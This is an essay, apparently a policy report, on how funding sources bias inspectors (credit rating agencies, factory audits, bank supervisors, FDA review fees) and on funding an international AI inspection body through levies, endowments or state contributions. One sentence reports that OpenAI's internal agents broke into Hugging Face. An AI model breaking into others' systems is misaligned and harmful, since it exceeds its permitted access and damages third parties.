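A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the years in between to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

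When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower bond ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had most to gain from being generous, or lower credit quality, where the issuer most needed a higher rating.

Comparing ratings of the same bond largely rules out the possibility that bonds had become safer. But when issuers started paying for ratings, they also gained the choice not to buy one. The link with higher fees suggests that the amount of money mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result by Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

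Neither comparison proves that the lower ratings were right. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

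That is a fair defence of the order in which the agencies ranked the securities, but an agency can rank everything correctly and still rate everything too highly. An AI inspector would often have to say whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, and if it judged every model slightly too generously, it could clear a dangerous one.

### Who paid for factory audits

Large brands often require their suppliers to pass an audit of working conditions, which either the brand or the supplier may pay for. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examined 16,795 audits that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. When the supplier paid, the auditors recorded fewer violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and safety.

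This study comes closer than the bond study to separating the effect of paying the auditor from the effect of choosing it. All the auditors worked for the same company, the brands nearly always decided which factories it would audit, and the analysis compared different audits of the same factory. But a supplier that was paying may have had some say in which auditing company to use. Nobody repeated the audits to check the results, so some of the factories may really have been in better condition when they paid.

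The researchers also found that audit teams recorded fewer violations when they included someone from the previous team. This could happen even if the factory paid nothing, because the returning auditor may have got on well with the managers, or looked for the same problems as last time and missed new ones.

*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a wider review of auditing by Short and Toffel, found that auditors were more lenient when they had long relationships with clients, could sell them other services or faced more competition. Competition presumably matters because clients can go elsewhere. An AI inspectorate with no rivals would avoid that pressure, and it could remove another reason for leniency by refusing to sell advice to developers.

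### Bank supervisors who live on fees

Public regulators are a closer comparison than private auditors, and many of them depend on money from the companies they regulate. According to the OECD, half of all regulators get all their funding from fees, which is especially common in water regulation. The OECD doesn't consider any single source of funding right for every regulator.

American banks provide an unusually good test, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks. State supervisors generally charge the banks for this work, while the federal supervisors who alternate with them generally don't. The law fixes the intervals between examinations, so a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient supervisor.

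*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors at the same bank. The federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (Agarwal, 2012), a summary of an early version of that paper, attributed part of the difference to capture, because state supervisors rely on fees from the banks. It also reported that states with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

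Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* later attributed the gap to the states' concern for their local economies and to differences in resources, rather than to supervisors hoping for jobs at the banks. Fees may have played a part, but a state government could want to protect a local bank even if the bank paid it nothing. A government that hosts an AI developer would have the same motive.

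Another clue comes from the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks and was funded by their fees. Washington Mutual, its largest payer, supplied up to 15 per cent of its fee income in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the office in a 2010 law, and its banks moved to other supervisors in 2011. Those banks then admitted to more bad loans. The share of their loans in serious trouble rose by about 0.4 percentage points compared with banks whose supervisor hadn't changed, or roughly 30 per cent of the average share.

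One of the new supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also gets its funding from bank fees. Banks can therefore pay for their supervision and still get a stricter supervisor. The comptroller's office collected fees from many more banks, so it depended less on any one of them, but its staff also had different standards and skills. The episode doesn't show which difference mattered more.

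### Drug reviews, fees and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992. It has relied increasingly on these fees over the past few decades, and critics worry that the fees could change the agency's incentives, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Companies pay the FDA, but they can't choose another regulator if they want to sell a drug in the United States.

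The fee for a major application is now more than $4 million, and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return, the FDA agreed to decide most applications by a deadline, which for a standard application was at first 12 months and later 10.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before one of these deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a severe warning on the label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

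FDA staff disputed the finding in a letter to the same journal, saying they couldn't reproduce it with the agency's own data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems afterwards. The deadlines may not explain all of this link, because difficult applications may both take longer to review and be more likely to involve a risky drug. The deadlines probably did some harm, but how much is hard to estimate.

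The FDA's review deadline may matter more than the fee drug companies pay, because the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. But a reviewer who still has an unanswered question two weeks before the deadline has a reason to stop asking, and would have that reason even if taxpayers covered the whole cost of the review.

In practice, the fees and deadlines are hard to separate, because companies agreed to pay largely to get faster decisions. The FDA's power to charge the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. ACUS (2023), a report for the US agency that studies administrative procedure, notes that some fee laws expire in this way and that payers were deeply involved in writing some fee laws. A regulator that missed its targets would have to ask for renewal while its payers were unhappy.

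Faster reviews also did a lot of good. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs under the fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn took at most about 56,000 years. Releasing an AI model earlier might also help people, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the benefits lost or the harm prevented by a delay.

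AI inspectors could easily run short of time, because developers might release many models at about the same time. The illustrative $80 million budget pays for 60 technical staff to test 30 models a year, or two person-years of work per model. If developers submitted 15 of those models at the start of a three-month period and the inspectors had to finish them all within it, the tests would need 30 person-years of work, but the staff could do only 15. Each model would get half the planned effort, even if developers paid nothing towards the inspections.

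The effect of a missed deadline also matters. When the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market, so the agency can at least choose to be late. Under the 30-day rule in MIRI's September 2025 draft treaty, overworked inspectors who missed the deadline would approve training runs by default.

### What changes with salaried inspectors and ten developers

A treaty body needn't create a market for lenient auditors, which was probably the biggest problem in Gujarat, because developers couldn't dismiss its inspectors or hire a rival team. A developer might be able to move to a country outside the treaty, but that is much harder than changing auditors. If the body used national institutes for some tests, it would have to decide which institute tested each developer. Otherwise, developers could choose the most lenient one.

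Individual inspectors would also have less to gain from a lenient report, since their salaries wouldn't depend on it. Keeping some staff away from the business side seems to help even within a company funded by its clients' fees. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied complex debt securities at a single rating agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings.

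The director would have more to worry about than the inspectors, because the director has to pay everyone. If a levy on developers paid for the whole $80 million and one company supplied 40 per cent of it, that company's $32 million would equal the budget for all the technical staff. The director could keep such a company happy by assigning a less experienced team to its models or asking for one more internal review before publishing, without falsifying anything. If ten companies paid equally, each would supply 10 per cent, which is less than Washington Mutual's share at its peak but still enough to notice.

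Whoever pays for inspections, it would be hard to keep inspectors from becoming familiar with the developers, because there are so few of them. If each of ten developers releases three major models a year, the same specialists will keep visiting the same offices. The body could rotate its teams, but it would lose some expertise each time, and few people may understand a particular developer's systems.

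Lenient inspectors would also be harder to catch than in Gujarat. Another engineer can repeat a pollution reading, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. There would also be few cases to check, since repeating 20 per cent of the tests would cover only six models a year. If inspectors wrongly cleared 29 per cent of models, the same as the rate of false readings in Gujarat, the six checks would have about a one in eight chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 12 models would reduce that chance to less than 2 per cent and cost about $16 million.

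Accurate reports would also need to have consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator had a record of punishing plants like them, sometimes by cutting off their electricity or water. If members of an AI inspection body ignored its findings, developers would have little reason to change anything, however honest the inspectors were.

### Do states get gentler treatment too?

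Money from states could bias inspectors in much the same way, but there is less evidence for this. Some of it comes from credit rating agencies that depended on someone other than the bond's issuer. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors wanted good ratings on these bonds because regulations let them hold less capital against highly rated ones. Changing who pays can therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

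Owners may have a similar influence. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two shareholders that together held about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. On the UN scale, the United States would supply a similar share of an inspection body's money (22 per cent), though a state that pays its dues doesn't own the organisation or profit from it.

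The World Bank provides a more direct example. In 2017 it was asking its members, including China, for more capital while preparing *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th, but stayed at 78th after staff changed some of the data. WilmerHale, a law firm that the bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that senior managers had pressured the staff responsible. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the bank's chief executive and by then led the International Monetary Fund, denied any wrongdoing and kept her job. The bank stopped publishing the ranking.

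Inspectors have also contradicted their largest funder. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which paid more of the IAEA's budget than any other country, claimed that Iraq had revived it, and invaded less than two weeks later partly on that basis. This is encouraging, but inspectors may find it harder to accuse a large funder of wrongdoing than to disagree with it about another country.

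Neither case shows how often this happens. A convincing study would compare inspectors' findings with independent checks of the same facilities, both in the countries that fund the inspectors most and in countries that pay little. An AI inspection body could collect that evidence about itself by having outside teams repeat some of its tests on American and Chinese models and on models from smaller contributors. With only a few dozen models a year, the body might need several years to detect anything but a large bias.

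## How could developers pay without controlling their inspectors?

Frontier developers could safely pay for much of an AI inspection body if a law set what they owed and the payments had no connection to any one inspection. They can easily afford it. But most of the money would come from a few American companies, so it would be safer for member states to owe the contributions and recover them from the developers in their own countries.

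### Fees, levies, pooled funds and endowments

A developer could pay an inspection fee or a levy. It could also give to a pooled fund with its competitors, or help create an endowment, a sum that the body invests so that it can live on the returns. An angry developer would gain very different things by refusing to pay:

| | Who sets the amount | Who collects it | Who assigns inspectors | What a refusal to pay achieves |
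|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection fee | The body, or a contract with the developer | The body | The body under a treaty, the developer in an ordinary audit market | It stops the inspection, unless the developer needs a report to sell its model |
| Levy | A formula in a law or treaty | A tax office or the body | The body | The developer gets a debt and a penalty, and inspections continue |
| Pooled voluntary fund | The contributors | The fund's manager | The fund's manager | The fund shrinks, and the developer pays no penalty |
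| Endowment | The donor, once | The trustees | The body | Nothing, once the donor has handed over the money |

Fees would also raise too little. Curl expects $10 million a year from them, assuming a price per audit of less than a sixth of the $1.3 million that a full test costs in the illustrative $80 million budget. Charging the full cost for all 30 models would raise $39 million, still under half of the budget. Curl points out that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with one set of financial reporting rules. If each of the 45 companies in his estimate paid that much, the body would collect $99 million, but the charge would effectively be a levy.

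Fees for individual tests would also let the body earn more by ordering extra tests and let a developer save money by calling a new model a minor update.

### How the American audit overseer gets its money

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. Its money arrives in four steps:

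1. The PCAOB drafts a yearly budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, approves it.
2. The PCAOB subtracts its other income and divides the rest between listed companies and brokers.
3. Each listed company pays in proportion to its average stock-market value over the previous year. Ordinary companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing.
4. If a company doesn't pay, it breaks securities law, and its auditor generally can't give it a clean audit opinion.

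Suppose the PCAOB needs $300 million from companies worth $60 trillion in total. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $5 million, regardless of what the inspectors have found about its auditor.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the companies whose accounts are audited, not from the audit firms it inspects. It spends the fines it collects on scholarships for accounting students, so it can't balance its budget by fining more firms. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a charge on large businesses that buy AI services. A levy on developers would be riskier, though they would still have no say over their inspectors.

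The companies that pay for the PCAOB can't withhold its funding, but the government can. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate dropped that provision. The PCAOB's chair also left that year at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, roughly 9 per cent less than the year before. An international body funded by a levy would have the same weakness if its members had to approve each budget, so it would still need a fallback budget.

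### How oil companies pay for spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds compensate people harmed by oil spills from tankers when the shipowner's insurance doesn't cover the whole loss. They don't inspect anything. But they do show how a treaty can charge companies directly:

1. Every year, each member government reports which companies in its territory received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea, and how much they received.
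2. The member states decide how much money the Funds need.
3. The Funds' secretariat divides that amount by the tonnes reported and bills each company.
4. A company that pays late owes interest. Its government must make sure that it pays, using penalties if necessary, but doesn't owe the money itself unless it has volunteered to.

If the Funds needed £30 million and governments reported 1.5 billion tonnes, the charge would be 2 pence a tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe £200,000.

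The system depends on honest reports from governments. A similar treaty for chemical spills, agreed in 1996, never took effect in its original form, partly because governments hadn't reported the cargo their companies received. The two countries that an AI body would need most are also mostly outside the oil treaty. The United States has its own oil spill fund and never joined, and in China the treaty applies only to Hong Kong.

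An oil company has little reason to want to influence the Funds, because the Funds mostly pay for accidents involving somebody else's tanker. AI inspectors, however, would be judging the companies that paid them. The oil treaty is good evidence that a levy can work across borders, but this difference makes it weak evidence that the inspectors would stay independent.

### Proposals for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels used in the paper, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, so four companies at the top of the range could supply $200 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose, pay and rotate the assessors, and give them a protected way to report interference.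 However, companies would join voluntarily, and the plan includes nothing to stop a dissatisfied company from leaving.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, which was probably the worst problem with Gujarat's pollution audits. But the industry fee funding the audits would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out.

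Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision and is funded by fees it charges the industry. The new body would test models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to take part in order to release a model in the United States. In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

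The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares industry funding to bond issuers paying credit rating agencies. FINRA tries to limit this kind of conflict of interest by having more public than industry representatives on its board, but the public representatives can acquire conflicts of their own. The article also questions whether European and Asian allies would accept standards from an American body funded by American companies. It recommends that only neutral sources fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while industry pays for shared testing equipment.

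An international body could split its budget in a similar way. In the illustrative budget, developers might pay the $25 million for computing and secure facilities, and states would pay the other $55 million. The developers would then have no influence over salaries or standards. But the states would need to guarantee the $25 million too, because inspectors can't test much without computers.

Accounting has already separated the people who write its rules from the industry that pays for them, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The profession ran its international standards committee as a club until the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than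 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The profession made these changes because it wanted the SEC's recognition. AI developers might need similar pressure, such as a rule against selling uninspected models in member countries.

### Could one large gift be enough?

An endowment would remove the need to ask anyone for money each year. If the trustees spent 4 per cent a year, $2 billion would support the $80 million body and $5 billion would support a $200 million one.

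The open letter in *An IAEA for AI* (cknoll, 2026) proposes that Anthropic offer the first $1 billion. A third party would hold the money until an agreed number of other contributors had joined, so that Anthropic wouldn't be paying alone. Other developers would have to contribute to be recognised as legitimate. At 4 per cent a year, the first $1 billion would provide $40 million, half of the $80 million budget.

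The larger problem is rising costs. If the cost of inspection rose by 30 per cent a year, an endowment that covered the whole budget at first would probably cover less than half of it after four years. The director would then have to ask for a second gift, which would give the donors influence again.

If a developer gave shares, the trustees would also have to sell them at once and avoid buying those of other AI companies. Inspectors who kept the shares would lose money whenever they published something that alarmed the developer's investors. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to an internal fund for public benefit, according to AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking that month, those shares would be worth $100 billion, and a fiftieth of them could endow the $80 million body.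 Anthropic hasn't said it will use them this way.

### Who pays the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic pays its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, but says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

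Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, two and a half times the illustrative budget of an international inspectorate.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they examine, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition.

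The non-profit evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and planned to pay for its work at Anthropic with its own funds. Six of its staff will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

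Another auditor, AVERI, refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Free use is safer than cash, but it is still substantial support, because computing for tests costs $15 million a year in the illustrative budget.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It is less clear who pays the last three. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work.

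OpenAI can limit what these evaluators see, no matter who pays them. None of them can read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

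Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that both developers had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. An international body's founding agreement would need to give it rights of access and publication, because independent funding can't.

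### A levy on OpenAI and Anthropic

The simplest levy would take a small percentage of each developer's revenue. In September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion, while Anthropic's was over $65 billion. These figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a whole year. A 0.1 per cent levy on them would raise about $135 million a year, about half from each company.

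The figure in OpenAI's own documents, which emerged in October, was close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). It was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Based on that figure and Anthropic's $65 billion from the end of July, the levy would raise $50 million from OpenAI and $65 million from Anthropic, or $115 million in total.

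The $20 billion gap between the two figures for OpenAI's revenue came from how they were calculated, not from lost business. One account is that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says instead that investors had added 70 per cent growth to an August figure of $40 billion. Either way, a levy law would need its own definition of revenue, and developers would lobby hard over the wording.

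Official accounts are more reliable than annualised figures, but they can be badly out of date. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). A levy in 2026 based on the previous year's accounts would have collected $4.6 million from Anthropic, a fourteenth of the $65 million. Quarterly bills would solve most of this problem. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

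A fixed percentage would also give the body a financial interest in the developers' success. If a critical report delayed a popular model, the developer would sell less and the body would receive less. The PCAOB avoids this by setting its budget first and then using a formula to divide the bill. If the inspection body needed $80 million and divided the bill between OpenAI and Anthropic in proportion to revenue, OpenAI would owe $35 million and Anthropic $45 million, or 0.07 per cent of revenue each. A fall in Anthropic's sales would then increase OpenAI's bill without reducing the body's income.

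That still leaves only two companies paying. If Anthropic refused to pay, the body would lose 57 per cent of its money, and a six-month reserve would run out in less than 11 months. The same reserve would last 27 months if the United States withheld a 22 per cent share. Both companies are American, so a single act of Congress could stop all the payments.

If no company could supply more than 20 per cent of the budget, at least five would have to pay for companies to fund the body in full. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are obvious candidates, and Chinese developers would have to pay too if China joined. If only OpenAI and Anthropic paid, they could contribute at most $32 million, and states would have to provide the other $48 million.

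### Revenue, computing power or training costs?

Revenue is fairly easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much danger a developer creates. Most of Google's revenue comes from advertising, so the law would have to define which part counts as AI revenue. A company that gives its models away might owe nothing. Models can also do damage before they bring in any revenue, as OpenAI's internal agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

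Profit would be a worse basis for charging developers. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of accounting adjustments, so it would have owed nothing despite $33 billion in revenue.

Computing power is more closely tied to the risk than revenue is, and developers need a lot of it even for models they never release. But a levy on declared computing power would give companies the same reason as governments to understate it. Spending on computing is a better basis for the levy because it appears in company accounts. It also seems to change more slowly than revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were about $18.8 billion, just over four times as high as a year earlier, while its revenue was 13 times as high.

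The law would have to specify whether a data centre's owner pays or the company that rents it. A levy on capital spending, like the one Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would fall mostly on owners. Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, so those companies would pay part of the cost of inspecting Anthropic's models. That isn't obviously unfair, since they profit from the models, and it would spread the cost among more companies.

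Training costs most closely match the work of testing new models. However, developers can use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and they would have a strong incentive to record training as something else. Inspectors would then have to dispute bookkeeping with them as well as safety. Revenue from AI services is probably the least bad basis for dividing a fixed budget among companies that sell AI, with computing costs as a substitute for those that sell little.

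### Should the companies that create the risk pay?

It seems fair for developers to pay, because they make money from frontier models while everyone else shares the danger. Taxpayers in Kenya, for example, didn't create the need for inspections in California. Even if a developer passed on a 0.07 per cent levy in full, a customer who paid $200 a month would pay only 14 cents more. Such a small charge wouldn't persuade anyone to build safer models, so the argument for it is fairness rather than incentives.

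The most serious objection is that developers could still capture the inspectorate. Even if they can't withhold a levy, they can lobby over its rate, as drug companies do when Congress renews the FDA's fees. They might also treat the inspectorate as a service they have bought and ask for faster tests in return. A levy formula that rarely changes and a rule that developers can't negotiate deadlines would both help.

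Critics also fear that certification will entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to handle it, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. A levy would cost small firms much less than a fee. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to spend about a quarter of it on a $1.3 million test, but would owe only $3,500 under a 0.07 per cent levy, and a threshold like the PCAOB's could exempt it from paying. The start-up would still have to prepare for the inspection.

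State laboratories are harder to charge than private developers. A military laboratory has no customers and perhaps no public accounts, and its government is unlikely to let an international body tax it. If private developers paid for everything, they would be subsidising the inspection of their state-owned rivals, so states have to pay for inspecting their own laboratories.

A company could also move its headquarters to a country outside the agreement. Few would do that to save 0.07 per cent of revenue, but some might do it to avoid inspection. Members could partly solve this by copying the oil treaty, which charges companies where the oil arrives, wherever they have their headquarters. They could charge for AI services sold to their residents and ban the sale of uninspected models. That would work only if the members included some large markets.

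### States that pay first and charge developers later

Under a hybrid, each state would owe the body a fixed share and could recover the money from its domestic developers. The oil treaty already allows something like this, since a government may volunteer to pay its companies' contributions.

If every UN member joined and the body divided an $80 million budget using the UN scale of assessments, the United States would owe $17.6 million. If Congress recovered all of it from OpenAI and Anthropic in proportion to revenue, OpenAI would pay $7.7 million and Anthropic $9.9 million, about 0.015 per cent of each company's revenue. China would owe $16 million and could charge its companies or use its own budget. Kenya would owe about $30,000 and would probably pay it from its own budget.

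The director would never have to collect money from a developer. If OpenAI went bankrupt or refused to pay its tax, the United States would still owe the full $17.6 million. The arrangement would also cover state laboratories, and each country could choose its own tax base without affecting the information inspectors received about computing power.

The hybrid is less fair than a direct levy. American developers would pay at most 22 per cent of the budget, although they create a much larger share of the work. Germany would owe $4.6 million but has few frontier developers to charge. It could tax AI services sold in Germany instead, but the United States has threatened tariffs over similar taxes on digital services. A small surcharge on countries that host many frontier developers would shift some of the cost to them.

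A government could also abuse the domestic levy by writing the formula so that a developer it disliked paid most of the bill. The founding agreement could require any such levy to use a general formula, but other members would struggle to enforce that rule against the United States or China.

The greatest danger is that a developer with a bad report would ask its own government to withhold the national contribution. A domestic levy makes withholding harder if the money doesn't need a new vote each year. Congress set up the PCAOB's funding outside the annual process for approving public spending, and it could let an AI levy go straight to the trustee bank that holds the body's deposits. Opponents would then have to repeal a law to stop the payments, whereas they could stop ordinary dues by leaving them out of the next budget.
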